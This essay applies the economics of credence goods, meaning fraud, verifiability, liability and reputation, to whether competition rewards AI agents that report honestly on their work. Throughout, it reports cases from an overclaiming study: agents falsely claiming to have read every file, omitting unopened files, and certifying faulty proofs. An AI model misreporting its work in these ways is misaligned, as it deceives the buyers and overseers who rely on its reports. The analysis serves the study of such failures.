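# Whether market competition rewards AI agents that honestly report task completion

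## What a completion report is and why buyers struggle to check it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that opens files, to carry out a task in several steps, and then reports back to whoever ordered the work. Google's Deep Research is a typical example. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of markets with AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes how it searches the web, evaluates what it finds and assembles a written report with no human overseeing the steps in between. An agent's completion report is its closing statement of what it did and whether the task is done. A buyer who did not watch the work often has little else to go on when deciding whether to use the result and whether to give the next job to a competitor's agent. Economists have long asked whether competition keeps mechanics and doctors honest when their customers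 cannot judge the work, and the same question now applies to the companies that build and sell AI agents.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes a test that shows the difficulty. The researchers planted four defects in the source code of a payments service, which had 221 files and about 11,500 lines, and asked agents for a one-page recommendation on whether to release it. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found three of the defects and told the user that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". The transcript, a complete log of the agent's actions, shows that it opened 175. The fourth defect, a running balance that ignores the direction of each entry, was in one of the 46 files it never opened.

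A false completion report claims work the agent did not do, or success it did not achieve. This definition leaves out intent, which economists usually include when they define fraud. Karni (2018), in a dictionary entry, defines fraud as misrepresenting information to persuade someone into a choice they would not otherwise have made. But it is hard to establish what an AI agent meant to do, and a buyer who releases faulty code bears the same loss whether or not the agent meant to deceive. Smyth and colleagues therefore compare only the agent's statement with its transcript.

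The same model, on the same job, also produced an honest failure report, meaning a report that the task, or part of it, was not done. In that run it opened 167 files. It told the user that it had read about 100 in full and had only searched the other 120 or so for particular patterns. It found two of the four defects. A buyer who laid the two reports side by side would probably prefer the false one, which offers complete coverage and an extra defect. (It did come from the slightly more thorough run, though not from a complete one.)

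Some reports mislead without stating anything false. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it did not mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. An agent can compile a file without seeing its contents. Smyth and colleagues class this as an omission and count it as misleading. It does not meet the definition of a false completion report, but a buyer who takes "compiled" to mean "read" is equally misinformed.

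### Search, experience and credence goods

The standard classification of goods by what buyers can judge began with the economist Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 distinguished search goods from experience goods. Buyers can assess a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before they pay, but they learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, for which the usual examples are repairs and medical treatment. Even after using a credence good, buyers cannot fully judge its quality or whether they needed it.

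Buyers can judge some qualities of an AI agent more easily than others. According to *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a theoretical study of competition between AI providers, users can usually observe price, interface quality and speed, but reliability and the eventual cost of errors often stay partly hidden even after use.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates two situations that the term "credence good" covers. Some research deals with customers who do not know what they need but notice how well they end up, such as whether their car runs. Other research deals with customers who know exactly what they want but can observe neither what they got nor its benefit, as with organic food or tuna that the seller describes as caught by dolphin-friendly methods. The file review is closer to the second situation, because the buyer knows they wanted every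 file read but cannot tell from the one-page brief whether that happened.

A completion report is close to a credence good, but strictly speaking the credence good is the work, and the report is a statement about it. If buyers could rely on that statement, most of the problem would go away. The agent's work can also leave a detailed record, which a mechanic's usually does not. Smyth and colleagues checked coverage by computer, counting a file as opened if the output of the agent's tools contained at least one line that occurs in no other file. A buyer with the transcript and some technical skill could do the same.

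This test would tell the buyer only a limited amount, however. One agent passed it by opening all 240 files in a collection of mathematical proofs, although it received only 57% of the lines. In other trials, agents given a faulty proof restated the bad step in its correct form and certified the proof as sound. A log can show that a file was open, but somebody competent has to review the file again to find out whether the agent reviewed it properly. Doing that for all 221 files costs as much as the original job.

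### Ways an expert can cheat

In research on credence goods, an "expert" is a seller who both diagnoses the buyer's problem and supplies the remedy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, classified the ways experts can take advantage of customers, along with two safeguards, and later researchers have largely kept their vocabulary. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, illustrate the frauds with a car's leaking cooler. The table adds the equivalents for a file review.

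| Term | Meaning | At the garage | In the file review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Supplying less than the problem needs | Replacing a gasket when the whole cooler is broken | Reading 175 files when the buyer needs all 221 read |
| Overtreatment | Supplying more than the problem needs | Replacing the cooler when a gasket would do | Reviewing all 221 files when one recent change needed checking |
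| Overcharging | Charging for more work than the seller did | Billing for a cooler after fitting a gasket | Reading 175 files and charging for 221 |
| Verifiability | The buyer can see which work the seller did, so the seller cannot charge for other work | Handing over the replaced part | Giving the buyer a trustworthy log of the files the agent opened |
| Liability | The seller must solve the problem, or pay if it remains | Repairing the car properly or forgoing payment | Finishing the review, or compensating the buyer for a missed defect |

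The false report on the payments service combines undertreatment with overcharging, at least where the buyer pays the price of a full review. In the model that Dulleck and colleagues use, the thorough service costs the seller *c*ₕ and sells for *p*ₕ, while the cheap one costs *c*ₗ. A seller who does the cheap work and charges for the thorough work earns *p*ₕ − *c*ₗ instead of *p*ₕ − *c*ₕ, so the gain from cheating is the cost saved, *c*ₕ − *c*ₗ. A buyer who needed the thorough service pays *p*ₕ and gets nothing of value. An honest failure report does not cure the undertreatment, but it lets the buyer order the rest of the work or refuse to pay for it.

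Neither safeguard prevents every kind of cheating. With verifiability alone, a mechanic can still fit a part the car did not need. Liability rules out undertreatment but still lets the seller inflate the bill, and it works only if someone can establish that the problem is still there.

### When the buyer finds out

Suppose an agent reports that it has repaired a faulty program. The buyer runs the program's tests and one of them fails. The buyer has caught the false report within minutes and knows which agent made it, and the payment may not have gone through yet.

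Suppose an agent reports that it has obtained a refund from an airline, but the money never arrives. The buyer notices some weeks later while looking through a bank statement. Similarly, the cooler in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's example may hold for some days with only a new gasket before it leaks again. The buyer is almost certain to discover such failures, but only after paying and perhaps after giving the same agent more work. The delay can be much longer. The defects that Smyth and colleagues planted in another job included a nightly backup that signals success while the remote copy fails, which a company may notice only when it needs the backup.

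The buyer may never find out that a file went unread. If the 46 unopened files contain no defect, the payments service will run as it would have after a full review, and the buyer won't notice that it paid for checks nobody made and carried a risk it didn't know about. If one of the files does contain a defect, it may surface months later as a discrepancy in somebody's accounts, with nothing to connect it to the review.

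This last case differs from economists' models of experts. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's basic model, the customer has either a minor or a major problem and receives either a cheap or an expensive treatment. A sufficient treatment is worth *v* to the customer and an insufficient one is worth 0. The customer is satisfied unless a major problem gets the cheap treatment, in which case the customer discovers afterwards what was needed and what the expert supplied. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, likewise assume that the customer can typically judge whether a service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary.

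That assumption holds for the failed test and the missing refund. With the unread file, all four combinations can look the same to the buyer, so undertreatment, the one fraud that the customer in the standard model always notices, can be as hard to detect as the others. The usual safeguards also weaken, because a buyer who has only the completion report can neither verify the work nor verify the result and hold the seller liable for it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that every earlier model they surveyed assumed customers could do one or the other.

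### Who responds to the market

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which ordinary training could produce false reports, neither of which requires an agent to think about customers or sales. A grader, meaning a person or AI model that scores an agent's work, may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing account of it, and may then reward both. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the agent always does what it reports. Training then doesn't distinguish doing the work from saying it is done, and the difference appears only when a real job turns out to be tedious. They did not test either explanation.

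Market competition affects an agent through the people who develop and buy it. Developers decide what to train for and which version to release, and buyers decide whose product to use. If buyers move towards agents whose work looks complete, the developers of those agents prosper, even if they don't know why. Developers have a commercial reason to spend money on preventing false reports if buyers leave over them. That incentive may be indirect for some developers, because, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, some providers build their own underlying models while others adapt a model bought from another firm. When a customer abandons an adapted agent, the firm that trained the model is affected only through the provider that bought it.

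Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied markets in which no court enforces promises and buyers can only threaten to stop dealing with a seller. For that threat to deter false completion reports, buyers must detect the reports and trace them to the seller, and there must be a more honest rival that buyers can recognise.

The detection probability is the chance that the buyer discovers a false completion report and traces it to the seller in time to react. If a buyer discovers one false report in five and traces half of those in time, the detection probability is 10%. An honest failure report needs no detection, since the buyer reads it on delivery. So if buyers were as likely to leave over an admitted failure as over a false report they had traced, a seller with honest agents would lose customers ten times as often, per unfinished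 job, as a seller whose agents always claimed success. These figures are invented, but the imbalance exists wherever some false reports go unnoticed.

Even when the damage is obvious, a buyer may be unable to trace it to skipped work. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The pain does not prove that the dentist skipped anything. A missed defect in a software review is similarly ambiguous. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 2% of the time when they had not. A missed defect is therefore good evidence of incomplete reading, but an agent that read everything would still miss about one in six.

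For a buyer to switch, a more honest rival has to exist and be better by enough to justify the switching cost, which is the money, time and set-up lost in moving to another seller. All twelve models Smyth and colleagues tested gave misleading accounts of more than half of their incomplete reviews, although the rates varied a good deal.

Recognising the better seller may be the hardest part. Claude Opus 5 gave both a false report and an honest one on the same job, so a buyer who has tried an agent a few times knows little about how often it misreports. Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers to rely on word of mouth and benchmarks (standardised performance tests), but to worry that developers tune their agents to the benchmarks. In research on food labels, McCluskey's *A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods* concludes that high-quality credence goods require both repeat purchases and third-party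 monitoring. Feddersen and Gilligan's *Saints and Markets* (2001) models how an activist who supplies information can lead firms to compete on a quality that consumers never observe. But buyers must be able to understand the information. *AI as a Credence Good* models two AI providers whose certificates are truthful but understood by only some users, and finds conditions under which both firms sell the low-quality product even though a better one is available.

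## What economic theory predicts for a single purchase

If a buyer and a seller deal only once, the seller has no repeat business to lose by cheating, so only the prices or the terms of the sale can keep the seller honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out when these are enough, and found that competing sellers who care only about money will sometimes serve every customer honestly.

In their model, the customer knows only the chance *h* that the problem is major rather than minor. Each seller posts a price *p*ₗ for the cheap service and *p*ₕ for the thorough one. The customer compares prices and picks a seller, who examines the problem, learns which service it needs, performs one of the two services and charges one of the two prices.

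The main result depends on four assumptions. Customers are all alike, in that they face the same *h* and value a solution equally (homogeneity). Once a seller has recommended a treatment, they have to accept it (commitment). The other two assumptions are the safeguards, verifiability and liability. If customers are alike and committed, either safeguard is enough for everyone to get exactly the work they need. With neither safeguard, no equilibrium has this property. (An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.)

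### A market for code reviews

Dulleck and colleagues designed the standard numerical example for an experiment with human players. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reuses it for simulations with AI models and changes one detail, so that a seller without customers earns nothing. This version is easier to solve and can be read as a market for code reviews.

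Four companies each want a software change reviewed, and four developers sell agents that do it. Each change is equally likely to be a small problem, which needs only a partial review, or a big one, which needs a full review. The agent can tell which, but the company can't. A sufficient review is worth 10 to the company and an insufficient one is worth nothing, though the company still has to pay for it. A partial review costs the developer 2 and a full one costs 6. A company that buys no review gets 1.6. Prices are whole numbers.

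Without verifiability or liability, a developer can deliver a partial review and bill for a full one. A developer interested only in money always does this, because a partial review costs only 2 whatever the company needs. Companies expect this. A partial review is enough half the time, so it is worth 5 to them on average, and after paying a price *p* they keep an average of 5 − *p*. They buy only if that is at least 1.6, which rules out any whole-number price above 3. Developers earn nothing at a price of 2, so the price settles at 3. Companies then average 2 (half keep 7 and half lose 3), developers average 1, and total income is 12.

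A developer who always did the right review would spend an average of 4 per job. At a price of 5 it would earn 1 per job, the same as the cheats earn now, and its customers would average 5 instead of 2. But a cheat can post the same price, make the same promise and earn 3 per job. The companies cannot tell the two apart, so they refuse to pay 5 to either, and an honest developer cannot win their business in a single purchase.

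The market without safeguards is also fragile. If the share of big problems rose from 50% to 55%, a partial review at a price of 3 would leave companies with 1.5 on average, and they would stop buying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also point out that if customers cannot even see whether any work was done, sellers do none and trade ends, however much a solution is worth.

Suppose the review is now verifiable because there is a trustworthy log of the files the agent opened. The developer can still choose the wrong review, and will choose whichever has the larger margin (price minus cost). At prices of 3 and 7, the margin is 1 on both, so the developer gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. Under the model's assumption that sellers are honest when dishonesty earns them no more, the company always gets a sufficient review. It pays 5 on average and keeps 5, and total income is 24.

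A rival cannot win customers by cutting the price of a full review from 7 to 6. It would then make no profit on full reviews, so companies would expect a partial review every time and gain only 2 on average. Raising the price to 8 would not win customers either, because the developer would do a full review every time and companies would again gain only 2. So competition pushes developers towards equal margins on full and partial reviews, *p*ₕ − *c*ₕ = *p*ₗ − *c*ₗ, as well as towards low prices.

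Under liability, the developer must deliver a sufficient review but can still lie about which kind it did. It does full reviews for big problems and partial ones for small problems, which costs 4 on average, and bills everyone for a full review. Companies look only at the higher price, and competition brings it down to 5. The developer loses 1 on each big problem and gains 3 on each small one, for an average gain of 1. Companies keep 5, and total income is again 24.

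| | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a partial / full review | Any / 3 | 3 / 7 | Any / 5 |
| Work done | Always partial | What the company needs | What the company needs |
| Report of which review it was | Always false | True | False for small problems |
| Average income, company / developer | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 | 5 / 1 |
| Total income | 12 | 24 | 24 |

Liability therefore ensures that the work is done, but not that it is reported honestly. The overcharging costs companies nothing on average, because the price of 5 already allows for it, but half of them receive a false account of what the agent did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's solution is to charge a single price for both services. Developers who charge a flat 5 for a guaranteed review gain nothing by lying about which kind of review they carried out.

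Competition affects the price much more than the work. Dulleck and colleagues calculate that if each company could deal with only one developer, it would pay 8 under liability, and 6 or 10 under verifiability, for the same reviews it would get under competition. Without safeguards, companies refuse to pay even a single developer more than 3, so competition can't lower the price if prices must be whole numbers. If prices could take any value, competition would lower the price from 3.4 to 2, and every review would still be partial.

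In the version Dulleck and colleagues designed, sellers can also earn 1.6 by staying out of the market. A lone seller without safeguards then prefers to stay out, because cheating one customer at a price of 3 earns only 1. With competition, a seller can serve several customers, so nearly all customers buy, but they all get the cheap service and the market achieves less than a seventh of the possible gains from trade.

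### Finding out what the job needs

In the example, developers learn for free and without error which review a change needs. A real agent may have to do much of a full review to find out. Equal margins then cause a new problem, because a developer that earns 1 on either job has no reason to pay for a diagnosis. If the diagnosis cost 0.5 and nobody could see whether the developer had made one, the developer would earn more by guessing.

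*Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) models a market where diagnosis is costly and payment can depend only on the customer's own evaluation. If the cheap treatment fails, the customer has to wait for the expensive one. The paper shows that the best outcome is always achievable if neither side minds the delay, but in fewer cases if they are impatient. It is also always achievable if one seller diagnoses and another treats. A company could try this by having one agent decide how much review a change needs and a competitor's agent carry it out. Relying on patience alone would be riskier, since a company may never notice that a partial review has failed.

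Agents are also bad at predicting how much work a job will take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict how many tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for) they would use on programming tasks. The models consistently underestimated, and their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. Human experts were not much better. Of the tasks they expected to take over an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task they expected to take under 15 minutes.

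*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that predicting the distribution of costs takes little compute, and that costs vary by a factor of 1.34 across repeated runs of an identical task description. A developer might therefore set prices that give equal margins on average over many jobs, even if it can't do so for each job.

### Buyers who understand margins

Equal margins work only if buyers can calculate them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call the assumption that customers know sellers' costs "very strong". It seems especially strong for AI agents, because few buyers can know what an agent costs to run.

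The example with verifiability turns out differently if companies look only at prices. One developer charges 3 and 7, and a rival charges 3 and 6. The rival looks like the better offer, but it makes no profit on full reviews, so it will do only partial ones. Companies that choose it average 2 instead of 5, and the honest developer loses its customers. The log would accurately show which review a company got, but the company wouldn't know which one it needed. Erlei and Meub found that their simulated AI buyers paid attention to low prices and ignored margins.

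Equal margins can also look unfair. In the example, the developer adds 50% to the cost of a partial review but only 17% to the cost of a full one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that customers would accept a garage making the same profit on a fuse as on a new engine, and expect that most people would punish it with "malicious gossip".

Buyers also differ, contrary to the homogeneity assumption, and this matters when a seller has market power. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that such a seller may diagnose honestly for customers who probably have minor problems and sell everyone else the expensive treatment without a serious diagnosis. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) likewise finds that sellers discriminate through the amount of advice they give. It finds too much treatment when customers differ mainly in the cost of serving them properly, while the 2006 survey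 reports too little when customers differ in how much they value a solution. A developer with few rivals could similarly tailor reviews for some clients and sell the rest a standard package.

### Leaving after the diagnosis

Under the commitment assumption, a company cannot hear the diagnosis and then take the job elsewhere. The assumption hardly matters under verifiability, because prices are close to costs and a second opinion would save the company nothing.

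Under liability it matters a good deal. The flat price of 5 works because the profit on small problems covers the loss on big ones. A rival could offer to handle only small problems, at a price of 3. If a second diagnosis cost companies less than 2, counting both the fee and their own time, they would try this rival first and go to a developer charging 5 only if their problem turned out to be big. Those developers would then lose 1 on every job and have to raise their price to 7.

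In the resulting market, some developers specialise in small problems and others in big ones. Overcharging disappears because a specialist in small problems who exaggerates the diagnosis loses the customer. The average price is still 5, but customers with big problems pay for two diagnoses. So customers' freedom to leave makes developers diagnose honestly, provided that liability already prevents undertreatment.

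Commitment may be a reasonable assumption for many code reviews. Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider it realistic when the repair is more or less a by-product of the diagnosis. An agent that has read enough files to say how much review a change needs has already done much of the review.

### What it costs to run an agent

Copying software costs almost nothing, which might seem to remove the motive for cheating. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers are honest even without a safeguard if basic and thorough service cost the same to provide, because skimping saves nothing. The same reasoning explains why customers in a model by the economist Winand Emons trust a monopolist that visibly installs enough capacity to treat everyone properly, since it has no better use for that capacity.

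Running an agent costs money, however. Bai and colleagues examined eight models on 500 real programming problems and found that this work used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code. At each step the model processes the whole history of the job again, so each file an agent opens adds to the cost of every later step. A developer paid a fixed price per job can therefore save a significant amount of money by having the agent stop early.

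Buyers could not judge how well the agent did the work from a token bill, either. For the same model and problem, the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while in the expensive runs the agent viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often. Customers who pay by the token also pay when the task fails, so liability does not protect them.

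Charging by the token instead tempts the seller to do more work than the buyer needs. If a developer in the review example added 50% to its costs, it would charge 3 for a partial review and 9 for a full one. It would earn 1 on the partial review and 3 on the full one, so it would sell everyone a full review. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) analyses this incentive for AI providers that choose how much computation to use on an answer. In its example, a provider can achieve 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1, and charges 25% above cost in either case. Users value each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, so they gain about $1.09 from the cheaper setting and $0.55 from the more expensive one. The provider, however, earns about $0.06 on the cheaper setting and $0.25 on the more expensive one. It can choose the more expensive setting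 and still keep its users, because its only competitor offers them even less than $0.55. In experiments with real models, the market was up to 19% inefficient by the paper's measure.

This assumes that users can see how much computation they bought. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco et al., 2025) treats AI model services as credence goods and argues that providers, particularly the growing number of small ones with less reputation to lose, have significant incentives to exploit what users cannot see. One method it describes is misreporting the number of tokens in a text.

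A percentage margin can be compatible with honesty when sellers are short of capacity. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that honesty then requires equal profit per unit of capacity, because a long job displaces several short ones. A developer short of chips could therefore charge by the token and have no reason to prolong a review. If it had idle chips, the same prices would reward unnecessary work. They advise customers to choose an expert with a long queue.

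### Reliability that few users recognise

*AI as a Credence Good* models two AI firms that each decide whether to offer a low-quality model or a more reliable one. Neither firm diagnoses users' problems or lies about its work. The reliable model gives each user a benefit *v*, but its slower speed reduces the user's payoff by *ℓ*. It also costs the firm an extra *c* per user to run and a fixed sum *F* to develop. The firm can then pay for truthful certification, such as an independent audit, before the two firms compete on price.

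Only a share *λ* of users understand the certificates, but all users notice the slower service. The reliable model's average advantage when users choose between the firms is therefore *λv* − *ℓ*, even though everyone who uses it gets the full benefit *v*. More certification raises *λ*.

Suppose, for illustration, that reliability is worth 2 to each user, but only one user in five understands the certificates, and raising that share would cost more than it is worth. On average, users then behave as if reliability were worth 0.4. If the reliable model's slower service reduces its value to them by 0.2 and it adds 0.2 to the firm's running costs, it has no commercial advantage, and neither firm will spend anything to develop it. Yet each user it served would produce a net gain of 1.6. If it served half the market, the gain would average 0.8 per user across the whole market, so developing it would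 be worthwhile at any cost below that.

The study calls this situation a quality trap because neither firm can profit by changing, although users and firms together would be better off with one reliable provider. Making it easier to switch would not help in this example, because most users see no reason to switch. Easier switching would increase the reward for reliability only if enough users understood the certificates for the perceived benefit to exceed the extra costs.

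Honest failure reports could put an agent at the same disadvantage. According to the study, more reliable systems may also decline to answer more often. Every buyer counts an admitted failure against the honest agent, as they would slower service, but only the few who can recognise a rival's false claim are attracted by its honesty.

The effect of liability does not depend on what users understand. Liability makes the low-quality model more expensive to supply, which narrows the range of development costs at which both firms would stay with it. According to the study, liability should be most useful where undetected errors cause large losses traceable to the provider.

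## What theory predicts when buyers can return or switch

Most buyers of AI agents have more than one job to offer, so a developer that cheats a buyer may lose that buyer's future business. Klein and Leffler showed that this threat keeps a seller honest only if the profit it expects from serving customers properly in future is worth more than what it would gain by cheating them once.

The prospect of repeat business keeps a seller honest only if honest work earns a profit. Klein and Leffler assume that all customers hear about a cheat by the next time they buy and never buy from that seller again. Even then, a seller always cheats if competition has pushed the price of good work down to its cost, because the business it would lose earns no profit.

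Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculates how much profit is enough. Suppose good work costs *c*ₕ, poor work costs *c*ₗ, and *r* is the interest rate between one purchase and the next. A seller that charges *p* for good work, does poor work and then leaves the market earns *p* − *c*ₗ. One that always does good work earns *p* − *c*ₕ on this job and every later one, which is worth (*p* − *c*ₕ)(1 + *r*)/*r* today. Good work is at least as profitable if

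*p* ≥ *c*ₕ + *r*(*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ).

The seller's profit on each job must at least equal the interest on what it could save by cheating. If customers notice poor work only with probability *q*, this minimum profit rises to (*r*/*q*)(*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ).

In the code review example, a full review costs the developer 6 and a partial one costs 2. Suppose a company knows it needs full reviews and would catch one partial review in ten, and the interest rate is 5% a year. If the company orders a review every week, a premium of about 0.04 keeps the developer honest. If it orders only one a year, the premium has to be 2, which raises the price from 6 to 8.

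Klein and Leffler add that a seller needs a smaller premium if it expects demand to grow, because it has more to lose by cheating. No premium works if everyone knows which sale will be the seller's last. The seller would cheat on that sale, so nobody would pay extra for it. The seller would then have nothing to lose by cheating on the sale before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale.

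### Competition and the premium

Normally a rival would undercut any price above cost, but Klein and Leffler argue that well-informed customers would refuse the lower price because a seller charging it would earn more by cheating. Rivals instead compete by spending the premium over cost on things that lose their value when customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive shop sign. This spending works like a deposit that the seller forfeits if customers catch it cheating.

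Equipment that the seller cannot resell serves the same purpose. A developer that has spent heavily on training its own model may therefore have more to lose than a small firm that adapts someone else's. But customers need to know roughly what good work costs to tell that a price is too low. Klein and Leffler suggest that customers who do not know this can look for conspicuous spending that the seller can recover only through repeat business.

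Competition can also make the threat of leaving more effective. In *Reputation and Competition* (2002), Hörner models a market where some firms can choose to work hard and others are inept. Customers see only the results of their own purchases and can switch for free. With only one firm, a long run of good results would convince customers that it was competent. They would then blame any failure on bad luck, and the firm could stop making an effort. With rivals, a disappointed customer can move to a firm that has never failed its customers, so even a firm with an excellent reputation has to keep working hard.

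Customers also punish firms that did nothing wrong. In Hörner's model, a firm that works hard sometimes still produces a bad result, and in the equilibria he studies, customers leave after a single one. Customers who had only completion reports to judge by would leave after a single admitted failure, so the firms with perfect records would be those that never admitted one.

### The cost of admitting failure

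A small model shows how often buyers would have to catch false reports for honesty to pay. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

An agent has failed to finish a job. If it says so, the buyer leaves with probability *a*. The buyer's future business is worth *R* to the developer, so the honest failure report costs *aR* on average. If the agent claims success instead, the developer receives an extra payment *G*, such as a fee that the buyer would otherwise have withheld. The buyer detects the false report with probability *q*. The developer then pays a penalty *L* and loses the buyer with probability *b*, so the false report costs *q*(*bR* + *L*) − *G* on average. Honesty pays when

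*q* > (*aR* + *G*) / (*bR* + *L*).

Suppose one buyer in five leaves after an admitted failure and three in five leave after detecting a false report, so *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6.

| Situation | *R* | *G* | *L* | Honesty pays if detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only future business is at stake | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| The developer is paid only for reported success | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
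| A detected false report also costs a penalty | 100 | 10 | 40 | 0.3 |
| No penalty, and the customer is worth half as much | 50 | 10 | 0 | 2/3 |

Buyers here are three times as likely to leave over a detected false report as over an admitted failure. Even in the simplest case, though, they must detect a third of false reports for honesty to be more profitable. If they detected only 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 240, or 24 times the extra payment. If a customer were worth only 25 and there were no penalty, honesty would not be more profitable even if buyers detected every false report.

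Easier switching has less effect than one might expect. Suppose it raises *a* and *b* by the same factor *k*. Without a penalty, the threshold becomes

*a*/*b* + *G*/(*kbR*).

The extra payment now matters less because the developer has more future business at risk. But the threshold cannot fall below *a*/*b*, which is 1/3 here, and *b* is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. When *b* reaches 1, the threshold with an extra payment of 10 has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.43. With a penalty of 40 as well, the same change raises the threshold slightly, from 0.30 to 0.31, because the penalty also matters less.

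If competition also lowers prices, even this small benefit may disappear, because the formula contains *a* and *b* only as *aR* and *bR*. If easier switching raised *a* to 0.3 and *b* to 0.9 while price competition cut the value of a customer by a third, the threshold would not change.

Competition may also change *a* and *b* by different amounts. Buyers who leave over an admitted failure hope a rival's agent will finish the job. If rivals' agents always claim success, they look more capable than they are, which raises *a*. But buyers who leave over a false report need a more honest rival, so *b* may stay low if such rivals are hard to recognise. If *a* were 0.4 and *b* were still 0.6, the threshold would be 2/3 even without an extra payment. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* provides evidence that unwelcome reports lose customers. It found that Californian drivers were 30% more likely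 to return to an inspection firm that had passed their vehicle than to one that had failed it.

The model leaves out the developer's effort to finish the job. It also treats the report as a deliberate choice, but an agent may misreport because of how it was trained, without its developer having compared the costs.

### Second opinions

A buyer can also consult a second seller before deciding whether to trust the first. Wolinsky's *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (1993) shows that second opinions and concern for reputation can both discipline experts, and that their relative importance depends on the cost of search and diagnosis. Second opinions may deter exaggeration even if most customers never seek one, because an expert does not know who will.

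A buyer can hire a second AI agent in minutes but still has to pay for its work. Properly checking a file review can cost as much as the original job.

Shopping around can also lead experts to put in less effort. In *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (2003), Pesendorfer and Wolinsky study experts who must make a costly effort to find out what a customer needs, when the customer cannot observe that effort but can collect several opinions and prices. They find that price competition can discourage this effort, and conclude that limiting price competition would make the market work better. A company that asks several agents to assess a job and hires the cheapest could run into the same problem, because careful assessment costs money and the company sees only the price and the recommendation.

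Making search cheaper can increase cheating at first. *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models experts who must solve the customer's problem but can recommend an unnecessarily expensive treatment. Some customers compare every expert for free, while the rest pay for each visit after the first. When cheating is fairly rare, a small fall in the cost of searching mostly increases competition among honest recommendations, which makes honesty less profitable, so more experts cheat. Once search is cheap enough, competition forces all of them to be honest. But the model assumes both liability and verifiability, so it does not cover an agent that skips work and reports it as done.

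*Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) allows for undertreatment, where an expert sells a repair that is too limited for the problem. Some experts in the model are honest and others are opportunistic. A customer can make at most two visits, to the same expert or to different ones, and returning to the first expert costs less than finding another. If an opportunistic expert sells a cheap repair for a serious problem and it fails, the customer learns that the problem is serious and that the expert cheated. But any expert would now recommend the thorough repair at the same price, so the customer returns to the first expert, who earns money on both repairs.

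In an example with the prices from the paper's figure, the cheap repair costs the customer 2 and the thorough one 5. Finding a new expert costs 1, and returning to the same expert costs nothing. Half of experts are honest, and half of problems are serious. According to the paper's formulas, opportunistic experts give the wrong recommendation every time, and customers accept it. A customer with a serious problem pays 7 instead of 5. If finding a new expert costs 0.5, opportunistic experts tell the truth about half of the minor problems but still undertreat every serious one.

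In the threshold model, *b* is zero for these customers because they detect the cheating and stay. Without a penalty, honesty is then never more profitable than cheating, however likely detection is. A company that has connected an agent to its files and accounts could be in a similar position, because having the same agent redo a job is easier than setting up a competitor's agent.

Xu and colleagues also find that customers can become worse off when more experts are honest. Customers then accept recommendations more readily, which gives the remaining opportunistic experts more reason to cheat. In their model, letting experts see a customer's previous diagnoses helps reduce undertreatment.

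### Honest sellers with something to prove

The sellers discussed so far cheat to save work or to keep customers who dislike bad news. In *Bad Reputation* (2003), Ely and Välimäki show that even a seller who wants only to do the right job may do the wrong one to avoid looking dishonest.

A mechanic serves a series of motorists, who each come once. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability. An honest mechanic wants what the motorist wants, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Motorists can see which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether the cars needed them.

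Suppose a motorist and an honest mechanic each gain 1 from the right repair and lose 2 from the wrong one, and that 100 engine replacements in a row would convince motorists that the mechanic is dishonest. An honest mechanic who has done 99 in a row now sees another car that needs a new engine. Replacing it earns the mechanic 1 but ends the business. A tune-up loses the mechanic 2 but proves that he does not replace every engine, and if motorists then keep coming, each later job earns 1. The mechanic does better with the tune-up if it leads to more than three further jobs.

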